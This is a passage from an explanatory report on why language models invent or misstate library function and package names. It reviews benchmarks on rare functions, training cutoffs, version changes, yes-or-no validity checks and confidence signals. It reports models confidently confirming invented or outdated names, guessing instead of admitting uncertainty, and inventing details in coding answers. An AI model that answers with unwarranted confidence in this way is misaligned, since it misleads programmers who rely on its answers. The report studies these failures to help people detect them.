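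### Why rare functions are harder, and what else comes with rarity

Each time a name occurs in the training data, training adjusts the model's weights slightly in favour of that name. After hundreds of occurrences, the exact spelling is by far the most probable continuation, but after two or three it may be only slightly more probable than other names that follow the same pattern. StarCoder2-15B provides some direct evidence because it was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts reflect how often each name occurred in its training data. Jain and colleagues found that it gave lower probabilities to the tokens of rare function names than to those of common ones. For GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not published, the counts are only a rough guide.

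Some of the gap may be due to other differences between rare and common functions, such as the length of their names. AWS has both `get_item` and `list_identity_pool_usage`, for example. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, it will complete a three-token name correctly 86% of the time and a ten-token name 60% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' data, correct Java methods had shorter signatures than incorrect ones. Length and popularity both helped to predict errors, but they were correlated, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Jain and colleagues balanced the number of required arguments in CloudAPIBench but not the length of the names.

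Jain and colleagues' low-frequency band also mixes functions that are rare because few people need them with functions that are rare because they are new. One of their examples of an invented name came from a task that needed a recently released AWS function. The 39% for rare functions is therefore an average over both kinds, and may understate how well the model does on old functions that it had a chance to learn.

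Regular naming can make rare functions easier to name. AWS function names usually consist of a verb and a noun, such as `delete_message`, so a model can sometimes work out a name it doesn't remember. Zhuo and colleagues' results for unfamiliar libraries suggest that this happens often. Some of GPT-4o's correct answers for rare functions may therefore be guesses based on the naming pattern. A model could do worse on equally common functions in a library with irregular or abbreviated names.

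Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are imprecise. They matched function names within files about AWS or Azure, and a name such as `delete` can belong to many functions, so a rare function with a common name would be placed in the high-frequency band. Such errors make the bands more alike, so the real difference between common and rare functions could be larger than the measured one.

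These complications matter less to a programmer who only wants to know when to be careful. Even if models fail on rare functions because the names are long, rarity is still a good warning sign. But programmers seldom know how rare a function is before they have its name. They can search public code for the name the model suggests, but the results will also show whether anyone uses such a function, so they no longer need to rely on the model's memory.

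### Models from 2025 and 2026

The strongest model in CloudAPIBench and WAPIIBench was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Later studies have tested newer models on related tasks, but they don't group functions by how often they occur in public code, so they don't show how far the difference between 94% and 39% has narrowed.

The gap between common and rare functions has probably narrowed somewhat. In CloudAPIBench, larger models generally named more of the medium-frequency and rare functions correctly, and developers have since trained much more capable models on more data. Accuracy probably improved most for medium-frequency functions, because the training data contains enough examples of them. A large improvement is less likely for functions that occur only once or twice. The newer models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* had made little progress on invented package names, which is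 another reason for caution.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, come closest to testing recall in 2025 models. They broke 500 Python problems down into facts about how to use library functions, about four per problem, and asked a model about each fact ten times. A fact counted as known if the correct answer was the most common reply. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and several versions of Qwen-3 and Llama 3.2. More of the facts counted as known for larger models and for OpenAI's closed models. The problems came from an established benchmark that was probably in the training data, so the results describe familiar functions better than obscure ones.

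For most facts, either nearly all of a model's ten replies were correct or almost none were. Feng and colleagues conclude that models either know a fact or are clearly aware that they don't. Their results support the divide between known and unknown facts, but they don't show that models are aware of what they don't know, because the study measured the share of correct replies. A model that confidently gave the same wrong function ten times would score zero, just like one that admitted ignorance every time.

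*RubberDuckBench* (2026), a small test of coding assistants, shows that newer models still invent details. OpenAI's o3 invented information in 10 of 15 cases, although it was among the best models overall. Grok 4 did so in 6. These counts include false statements about a project as well as about libraries, so they don't show how often the models invented function names.

*GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on two little-used scientific packages: ParShift, which analyses conversations, and pyclugen, which generates artificial data for testing clustering methods. GPT-4.1 wrote a working program in every run, while most of the other models succeeded in fewer than half. The study shows that a good model can use an unfamiliar package when given its documentation. Because the prompts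 included that documentation, the study didn't test whether GPT-4.1 could name the functions from memory.

Researchers also define uncommon libraries very differently. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) selected "less common" libraries, meaning those that appear in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub. Such a library could still have functions that occur thousands of times, which CloudAPIBench would classify as high-frequency. A good score on these libraries is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles functions that occur fewer than ten times.

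CloudAPIBench, AutoAPIEval and WAPIIBench use Python, Java and JavaScript, which have an enormous amount of public code. In a language with a small community, even a central function may appear less often than a minor one in Python. Models would probably do worse there, but these results can't show by how much.

A model can also give the correct name of a class or function but import it from the wrong place. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python programs that models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, had written for frameworks such as LangChain, a library for building applications around language models. It found 228 errors in the import statements. In 93 cases the class or function was real but the path was wrong, and only 28 imports referred to something that didn't exist anywhere in the library.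 For example, a program imported `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, although the class is in a separate package, `langchain_openai`.

By the strict definition, neither `langchain.chat_models.ChatOpenAI` nor `numpy.linalg.lu` exists. The LangChain name is still a much better answer, because searching for `ChatOpenAI` leads to the right class. Models may have learned many of these wrong paths from code that was correct when it was written, since LangChain's developers often move classes between modules.

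## New, renamed and removed functions

The developers of LangChain and other libraries keep adding, renaming and removing functions, while models learn from code written over many years. A model's answer can be out of date for three reasons.

A model whose training data predates a new function, such as `numpy.top_k`, can't tell it from a plausible invention, such as `numpy.linalg.lu`. It will probably confirm both about equally often, so its answer is nearly worthless. A cautious model will mostly say, wrongly, that the new function doesn't exist. If the programmer describes the task instead of naming the function, the model can name it only by a lucky guess, and it may well suggest an older method or invent a substitute.

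A function released shortly before the cutoff appears only rarely in the training data. The documentation and release notes mention it, but programmers take months or years to upgrade and write code that calls it. It remains a low-frequency API for that model, which is again likely to deny that the function exists or invent a substitute.

A renamed or removed function has the opposite problem. The model will probably confirm the old name because it appears in years of tutorials, forum answers and projects that few people go back to correct. For anyone with the new version, that is a false confirmation. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) attributes models' continued recommendation of outdated functions to training data that mixes code for old and new versions of the same library.

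### One name, two right answers

If a programmer asks whether `scipy.histogram` exists, the correct answer is yes for SciPy 1.11 but no for SciPy 1.15. SciPy used to offer many NumPy functions under its own name, including this one. Its replacement is `numpy.histogram`. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the removal among changes collected from SciPy versions 1.12.0 to 1.15.0. The table also includes a new Rust function and a changed parameter in seaborn, a Python charting library.

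| Question | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Does `scipy.histogram` exist? | SciPy 1.11: yes | SciPy 1.15: no, use `numpy.histogram` |
| Does Rust have `slice::first_chunk_mut`? | Before 1.77.0: not as a stable function | From 1.77.0 (March 2024): yes |
| Should `seaborn.violinplot` get a `bw` argument? | Before 0.13.0: yes | 0.13.0: no, use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` |

Answers about older versions of a library still matter. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need. Many projects fixed a library at a version well behind the latest, sometimes by several years. A model that always described the newest release would be wrong for those projects.

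Developers usually deprecate a function before they remove it, meaning it still works but they advise against using it. During that period, the best answer is "yes, but use the replacement". According to Ashik and colleagues, an earlier study by Wang and others found that models used deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries. Suggesting a deprecated function is bad advice, but it becomes false confirmation only once the developers remove the function, which can happen without any change in the model.

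### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Rust is a good language for measuring the effect of a model's training cutoff because a new version comes out about every six weeks. *RustEvo^2* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) covers 588 API changes, 380 in Rust's own libraries and the rest in 15 popular crates. A language model turned each change into a programming task with tests. A typical task describes a job that the new or changed function does, without naming the function.

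The cutoff comparison used 204 tasks based on changes from July to October 2023 and 220 based on changes from September 2024 to January 2025. It included five models with cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the models solved on the first attempt, both when working from memory and when the prompt described the relevant function.

| Condition | Changes before the cutoff | Changes after the cutoff |
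|---|---|---|
| From memory | 56.1 | 32.5 |
| With the function described | 70.9 | 41.4 |

The models' ignorance of the newer functions could explain part of the drop from 56.1% to 32.5%. If it were the only cause, describing the function should have closed most of the gap, but the gap grew from 24 points to 30. Liang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to apply information about functions they have never seen. The later tasks may also be harder, since the two groups have no tasks in common. Either way, the 24-point gap is not a clean measure of how much a training cutoff lowers performance.

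Models still solved a third of the tasks that depended on functions from after their cutoff. Liang and colleagues think the models worked out what the functions do from their names or from similar older functions. The models may also have seen some of them in experimental code. Rust's developers offer many new functions in experimental form before declaring them stable, and the benchmark dates a function by when it became stable.

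A model may learn little about a function released just before its cutoff. The Rust function `first_chunk_mut`, which gives access to the first few elements of a sequence as a fixed-size array, became stable in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff in April 2024, was given a task that called for the function but wrote an older workaround that bypasses Rust's memory-safety checks. When the researchers told it about the change, it used the new function correctly. They describe the function as having been stable well before the cutoff, but programmers had only about a month to publish code that used it.

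The workaround ran, so a programmer who only wanted working code would have noticed nothing wrong. When a model lacks information about a new function, the most common result is probably that its answers leave the function out and the programmer never learns that it exists.

### Choosing the right version from memory

A model can also mix up the versions of a library that its training data covered well. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 Python problems, each tied to a particular version of one of 26 libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models could have learned them in training. Each prompt named the version, and the researchers ran the resulting code with that version installed.

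The best models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini passed `bw=1.5` to `seaborn.violinplot` although the prompt specified seaborn 0.13.0. Success rates were lowest, at 25% to 50%, on problems that needed a newly added feature, and highest, at 55% to 65%, on problems where a function's behaviour had changed but its name and parameters had not. In Rust, by contrast, Liang and colleagues found that changes in behaviour were the hardest kind, even when the prompt described the function.

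GitChameleon's tests fail for any bug, so the models' failure on half the problems does not mean that half the function names were wrong. When models were given the error message from a simple test and tried again, success rates rose by about 10 to 20 points for most models. This supports Willison's view that running the code catches many of these mistakes.

Some earlier benchmarks compared text instead of running the code. *VersiCode* (2024) asked models to fill in names for a stated library version and compared the result with the original text. LibEvolutionEval (2024) covered eight libraries. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) reports that version-specific documentation improved results on LibEvolutionEval, but Cipollone and colleagues object that most of the benchmark's questions concern functions that never changed. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) ran the code, but it used changes that the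 researchers had made up so that no model could have learned them. It is therefore useful for testing ways to teach a model about an update, but not for measuring how often models go wrong on real releases.

### The newest and largest test

LibEvoBench is much larger and includes newer models, up to GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Cipollone and colleagues tracked more than 16,000 functions, methods and other public names through 29 versions of PyTorch (a machine-learning library), NumPy and SciPy. They call a function stable if it stayed the same in every version they covered, and evolving if developers added it, removed it or changed its parameters during that time.

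One of their tasks is close to what a programmer asks when looking for a function. The model gets the module, the library version and a description with the function's name blanked out, and has to supply the name. The researchers check each answer against records of what every version contained, so they can tell a real function that is wrong for the job from a name that never appeared in any version they examined, which is most likely an invention. The table shows the PyTorch results in percent, with the last two columns showing how the models went wrong on evolving functions.

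| Model | Stable functions named correctly | Evolving functions named correctly | Wrong but real function | Name never seen in the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4 | 86.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 84.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.4 | 63.7 | 7.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 52.7 | 8.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 | 33.8 |

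For 38.5% of the evolving functions, GPT-5 gave a name that PyTorch has apparently never had. GPT-5.4, a later model in the same family, did so for only 5.0%. Opinions of such answers formed in 2025 are therefore out of date for the strongest models. The gap between stable and evolving functions has narrowed but not disappeared.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the errors are mostly confusion, where a model picks a real function that is wrong for the job. This holds for the strongest models in this table, though only narrowly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 is an exception, having invented a PyTorch name almost five times as often as it chose the wrong real one. For NumPy, confusion was more common than invention in every model they report in full. PyTorch has changed more, which may lead models to invent more names.

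Less than 1% of answers in this task used a name from the wrong version. This is only weak evidence against the idea that old names crowd out new ones, because the task describes a function and asks what it is called, which does little to prompt an old name. It never gives the model an old name, such as `scipy.histogram`, and asks whether it still exists. The researchers attribute the low rate to models falling back on common functions that exist in nearly every version, which hides gaps in their knowledge of the rest.

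Models' outdated knowledge is easier to see in a function's parameters than in its name. When Cipollone and colleagues gave models a function's name and version and asked for all its parameters, the strongest models included parameters from another version at rates of roughly 4% to 7%, and several weaker models exceeded 10%. A programmer who asks whether a function takes a `bw` argument is therefore more likely to get an outdated answer than one who asks for the function's name.

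Stating the library version made almost no difference when models had to complete a line of real code. When the prompt included a description of the function, adding the version changed accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models could reason at length, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points. It still makes sense to state the version, if only because a colleague or a search tool needs it, but programmers can't count on the model to adjust its answer.

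### A cutoff or a shortage of examples

Models did worse on evolving functions in later library releases. In PyTorch, the gap between scores on stable and evolving functions grew from 5.6 points in the oldest release to 11.5 in the newest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1. Reasoning raised the scores, but the trend remained.

Accuracy may be lower on later releases because they came too close to the cutoff, or after it. Cipollone and colleagues checked this by comparing release dates with the cutoffs that developers published. Among models whose cutoff fell in the middle of the releases, accuracy on evolving functions had already dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff, and it dropped by another 8.3 points after it.

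The results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are stronger evidence, because these models did worse on functions from later releases even though their training cutoffs came after every release in the test. The researchers attribute this to how much code people had written for each version by the time the models were trained.

That is plausible and fits the results for rare functions in general, but the researchers did not count how often each function appeared in public code. Functions added to a mature library may also be more specialised than its original ones. NumPy users needed to sum arrays long before they needed `numpy.top_k`. If so, some of the newer functions will stay rare, and a later training cutoff will help less with those.

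The researchers also point out that accuracy on stable functions did not fall near the cutoff. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a stable function has by definition been in the library since the oldest version tested. The model was therefore trained on years of code that uses it, whichever release the question is about.

### The same questions three years later

Two studies of package names also help separate age from rarity, because they gave the same prompts to models about two years apart. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) divided its prompts into a "recent" set and an "all-time" set. Half of each set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The recent questions were the most popular ones from 2023, and the all-time questions were the most popular from all earlier years. The other half were programming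 tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of the most downloaded packages, using downloads in 2023 for the recent set and before 2023 for the all-time set.

All 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested on Python invented package names more often in response to prompts about recent topics, by about 10% on average. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the summary and figure both show that recent topics were worse. They attribute at least part of the difference to the models' training cutoff, which seemed reasonable for models from 2023 and early 2024.

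*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the prompts in April 2026 with five newer models. Their overall rates of invention matter less here than the comparison between the two sets:

| Source of the prompts | All-time topics | Recent topics (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 4.79% | 5.44% |

These are percentages of all the packages that the models mentioned. All five models did worse on the recent topics in both halves, but those topics were no longer recent by 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a published cutoff of August 2025, more than a year and a half after the last question, so the cutoff can't explain the gap, at least for that model.

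The most likely remaining explanation is that the 2023 questions are about rarer topics. The most popular questions of all time tend to be about common, basic tasks, whereas a single year's most popular questions come from a much smaller pool and will include more specialised ones. The difference may therefore have little to do with the year 2023 itself. One could test this with the most popular questions from a single earlier year, such as 2015. If models also invented more packages for those than for the all-time questions, the cause would be how the questions were selected rather than their date.

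Results from the package-based prompts are harder to interpret. When a package was among the most downloaded in both periods, Spracklen and colleagues removed it from one set, but they don't say clearly which. Their stated aim of finding newly popular packages suggests they removed it from the recent set. If so, the recent prompts would lack the best-known packages and should be harder for that reason alone.

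Knowing whether the gap has narrowed since 2024 would also help, because any part of it caused by the cutoff should have disappeared by now. Spracklen and colleagues do not make clear whether their 10% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the 2026 gaps are 36% for Stack Overflow questions and 14% for the other tasks, so the gap has not narrowed if the 10% is also relative, but it has shrunk greatly if the 10% is in percentage points. The later study also counted package names differently and warns that newer models may have seen the prompts during training.

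Old package names, unlike old function names, seem to cause little trouble. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 Python packages that were available between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared from PyPI. Only 133 of them were among the names the models invented, about 0.17% of the total. Most of the deleted packages were probably obscure, so little old code mentioned them.

### Whether models know their own cutoff

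A training cutoff would be manageable for programmers if models flagged releases newer than their training data. That requires a fairly accurate estimate of their own cutoff. The available tests give reason to doubt that models have one, though these tests use news and financial data rather than libraries.

A model asked for its training cutoff can give a date that is wrong by years. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 to find the date at which their accuracy fell. Grok 4's accuracy fell in late 2024, consistent with its developer's published cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was in 2024 and the test found a sharp drop at September 2023.

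Many models nevertheless declined to answer questions about later events. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, Grok 4 77% and gpt-oss-120b only 32%. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model the researchers describe in detail, declined 13%. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge seems to become sparser well before its stated cutoff, as it declined nearly half the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, compared with 29% of those about earlier events.

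The models would probably do worse on questions about libraries than these rates suggest. The prompt included instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, which few programmers include in theirs. Some of the questions also contained a date, such as one about a shooting on December 4, 2024. "Does `numpy.top_k` exist?" has no date to suggest that the function might be new.

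Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models for figures from specific dates, such as the US inflation rate in June 2023, and asked whether they knew the answer or were guessing. GPT-5 chose the right figure for 76% of the facts in the main comparison but said it knew only 38% of the facts in the full set. When it said it didn't know, it still chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. Llama 3.3 70B instead claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021.

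A model that underestimates what it knows, as GPT-5 does, would wrongly deny that a function exists, or say "I'm not sure", when it could have named the function correctly. One that overestimates its knowledge, as Llama does, would wrongly confirm that a function exists or give outdated advice. The published cutoff doesn't show which error to expect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything after its stated cutoff although its knowledge extended past it, and warns that the difference can be a few months. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models failed to express doubt about events close to the cutoff, the period in which recently released functions fall.

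Cipollone and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model detects such a gap in its knowledge of a library. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the version, and it never used the tool. All of those versions were older than its training cutoff, so their dates gave no sign that they were missing from its training data. A model that searched only when a release was newer than its cutoff would not have searched either, and would have made the same mistakes on functions that were rare in its training data.

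## Asking directly whether a name exists

A programmer can ask a model whether a name exists without requesting code. When researchers asked models from 2023 and 2024 this about Python packages, accuracy varied widely. The best model was right about 90% of the time, while the worst did only slightly better than chance on package names from its own answers. No published test appears to have asked 2026 models the same question, or asked any model about functions.

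### A yes-or-no test of package names

Spracklen and colleagues collected real and invented package names that models had produced for Python tasks. They drew random samples and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" They counted a name as real if PyPI listed it in January 2024. Each model judged names from its own answers and from other models' answers.

| Model | Precision, own names | Recall, own names | Precision, others' names | Recall, others' names |
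|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Precision is how often a given verdict, such as "valid", is correct. Recall is how often the model correctly labels a given kind of name, such as real packages. The figures in the table look like averages over real and invented names. Spracklen and colleagues report that CodeLlama called most packages valid, so its recall should be close to 1 for real names and very low for invented ones. The table gives its recall as 0.60, which fits an average of the two but not either one alone.

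If that is right, and if the samples held equal numbers of real and invented names, one can work out roughly how often each model said yes. Let *a* be the share of real names that a model calls valid and *b* the share of invented names that it calls valid. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{1-b}{(1-a)+(1-b)}\right)$$

For CodeLlama's own names, the solution consistent with its tendency to say yes is *a* ≈ 0.91 and *b* ≈ 0.71, meaning that it confirmed about nine in ten real packages and seven in ten of the names it had invented. For GPT-4 Turbo, the same calculation gives about 0.89 and 0.11. A "yes" from GPT-4 Turbo would multiply the odds that a name is real by about 8, while a "yes" from CodeLlama would multiply them by only 1.3. CodeLlama's "no" is rare but is better evidence than its "yes", because it would roughly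 triple the odds that the name is invented.

Spracklen and colleagues conclude that models implicitly understand their own patterns of error, but the comparison with other models' names gives little support for that. GPT-3.5 did better on its own names, while the other three models did slightly better on other models' names. General familiarity with Python packages could explain all these scores.

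The real names in the test came from models' answers, and models mostly suggest popular packages, so the test could be easier than the questions programmers most need to ask. A model could score well by saying yes to every name it recognised and no to the rest, but it would then say that obscure packages don't exist. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to include real packages that few people use.

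The question should also name the language or registry. Of the 76,489 distinct names that models invented for Python in the main study, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages on npm. For those names, "does this package exist?" has a different answer from "is this on PyPI?".

### Why a model can invent a name and then reject it

GPT-4 Turbo could reject most of the names it had invented because composing a name and judging one are different tasks. A model that has written `from numpy.linalg import` has to put something next. If every alternative to `lu` is less likely, `lu` is the most likely continuation even with a probability of only 0.35. When someone asks whether `numpy.linalg.lu` exists, the model already has the whole name and only has to choose between "yes" and "no".

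Composing an answer is also much harder than answering yes or no. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 times, while a random answer to "was she born on 4 January?" is right half the time if half the dates offered are correct. Function names are similar, since for every real function in a module there are many plausible names that nobody has used. The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable. A score of 60% would be impressive for naming obscure functions from memory, but it is close to chance for yes-or-no questions.

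Asking whether a function exists allows the model to answer no, while asking for code calls for a function name. In Dasu and colleagues' tests with planted names and impossible tasks, 29% of the hallucinations from the three best models came with a warning, compared with 4% for two of the oldest. Asking directly might reveal uncertainty that a model leaves out when asked for code.

Judging has its own pitfalls, however, since `numpy.linalg.lu` may look right even to a model that would never have written it.

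### Asking a model to recheck its own answer

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama could correct their own answers by rejecting package names they had invented. After a model listed the packages for a task, they asked it whether those packages were valid. If it rejected one, they had it answer again without that package, up to five times. The share of invented names fell from 16.14% to 13.04% for DeepSeek Coder but only from 26.28% to 25.51% for CodeLlama.

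CodeLlama's bias towards "valid" accounts for its result. The recheck changes nothing unless the model rejects a name, and CodeLlama seldom did.

DeepSeek's result is more puzzling, because it had judged about 80% of names correctly in the yes-or-no test. Of every 100 names in its answers, about 16 are invented. If it is equally accurate on real and invented names, it would reject about 13 of those 16 and 17 of the 84 real ones. Deleting all 30 would leave about 3 invented names among 70, which is less than 5%. The measured rate was 13%, so DeepSeek probably replaced many of the rejected names with new invented ones, though it may also have judged names less accurately during the recheck than in the test.

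A programmer might therefore do better to discard the rejected names than to ask for replacements, but by the same estimate, more than half of the discarded names would be real packages.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* repeated the recheck in 2026 on much harder prompts. For each of three small models, it used 200 prompts chosen because more than half of the model's answers to them contained an invented package.

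| Model | Invented share of names, before | After | Answers with at least one real package, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 41% | 23% | 83% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 27% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 39% | 82% | 77% |

The recheck cut the problem nearly in half for DeepSeek and Qwen3, a much larger improvement than DeepSeek had shown in the earlier study. A likely reason is that these answers contained more invented names to begin with, so a smaller share of the names they rejected were real packages. Llama-3.1-8B hardly improved, and may share CodeLlama's bias. A programmer can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, but can test it by asking about a few names that are certainly invented.

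Another option is to ask a different model, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 85 coding prompts that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had repeatedly failed. The larger model failed 71 of them, often inventing the same names, such as `pdfgenius`. Raj and Sahu suggest pairing models from different families instead, but did not test this.

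Their result probably overstates how much models have in common. Many of the prompts were bait that pushed any model towards a particular kind of name, and half of the names their detector flagged were in fact registered on PyPI. The larger model was also writing code, not judging names. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same families. Their yes-or-no test suggests that the quality of the second model matters most, since GPT-4 Turbo judged other models' names better than any of those models judged their own.

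### What a name's probability reveals

Jain and colleagues' confidence score, the lowest probability among the tokens of a name as the model writes it, is another clue to whether the name is real. They left a call's arguments out of the score because a model can give an argument a low probability simply because several values would work. The same can happen when several names would work. The table below uses made-up probabilities and treats each part of a name as one token.

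| Name that the model writes | `numpy` | `linalg` | Function | Lowest | Exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `numpy.linalg.qr` | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| `numpy.linalg.solve` | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| `numpy.linalg.lu`, from model A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| `numpy.linalg.lu`, from model B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 in their final experiments. At that threshold, the score correctly passes `qr` and flags model A's `lu`. It wrongly flags `solve`, which is real, because the model gave much of the remaining probability to `inv`, another real function that would also work. It also wrongly passes model B's `lu`, because model B regularly generates that made-up name.

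Models often repeat the same invented name, at least for packages. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name with a 90% chance of appearing in each answer would appear in all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so many of the repeated names must have been close to certain to appear. A confidence threshold would probably catch many of the names invented only once and miss most of those invented repeatedly.

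### Features that mark a name as known

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked small Gemma 2 models for facts about each one, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

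They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For instance, a "known" feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature responded to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

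The researchers tested whether these features affect what a model says by changing their strength in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's influence made it decline far fewer. When they strengthened the "known" feature and asked about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, the model made up an answer instead of declining, as it normally did. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

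"Turquoise Submarine" and `numpy.linalg.lu` both combine familiar parts into a name for something that doesn't exist. Similar features could plausibly respond to function names, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test any code.

Even if they do, a function flagged as "unknown" may still exist. The "unknown" features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training cutoff. A model that relied on the same kind of signal for libraries would reject `numpy.linalg.lu` correctly and `numpy.top_k` wrongly, and it would tend to reject old functions that were rare in its training data. The signal could still be a good guide to when a programmer should look something up.

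There is less evidence from code. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites work by Healy and others in which a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output) indicated a risk of hallucination when the model chose which tool to call. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) cites several studies for the claim that internal states can help detect hallucinations in code as well as in text. Choosing a tool from a list and writing correct code both differ from recognising a name. Kadavath and colleagues' results on how well models judge proposed answers did not cover library names either.

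For package names, the most direct evidence comes from an attempt to strengthen models' distinction between real and invented names. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* located the five weight matrices in a model that most affected its preference for invented names over real ones, and adjusted them using only 50 prompts. On other prompts, the average share of invented names in three small models fell from 44% to 15%. Editing five random matrices worked less well.

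An edit this small is unlikely to have taught the models a list of packages, which suggests that they could already distinguish real names from invented ones to some degree. They may also just have learned to prefer the most familiar packages. The benefit was much smaller when the models wrote whole programs, where the share of invented packages fell by only 13% in relative terms.

### The incentive to guess

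A model could have a useful internal signal and still answer "yes" or "no" with unwarranted confidence. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because developers who use such tests to choose between models will tend to pick models that guess.

Permission to abstain may not be enough to stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

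Yes-or-no questions make guessing especially attractive, because even a random answer is often right. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can then expect

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, it always pays to answer. With a penalty of one point, it pays only above 50%, and with a penalty of three points only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence beside them.

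This argument applies well to coding tests. Dasu and colleagues point out that developers evaluate coding assistants almost entirely on tasks that have a solution. A model can therefore rarely earn points for correctly objecting that a function doesn't exist.

Still, the argument explains only why a model answers at all, not whether it says yes or no. CodeLlama leaned heavily towards "valid" and GPT-4 Turbo apparently did not, although developers have judged both by similar tests. If most names in a model's training data are real, "yes" is the better guess, which might explain CodeLlama's bias but not why other models didn't share it.

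Developers can also train models not to guess. As Ferrando and colleagues note, Google reported that adding examples of refusals to Gemma 2's training data improved the model's factual accuracy. Better scoring would encourage more such training, but it wouldn't teach a model which functions exist. A model that can't distinguish an obscure function from an invented one could at best learn to answer "I'm not sure" about both.

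### The missing test of functions

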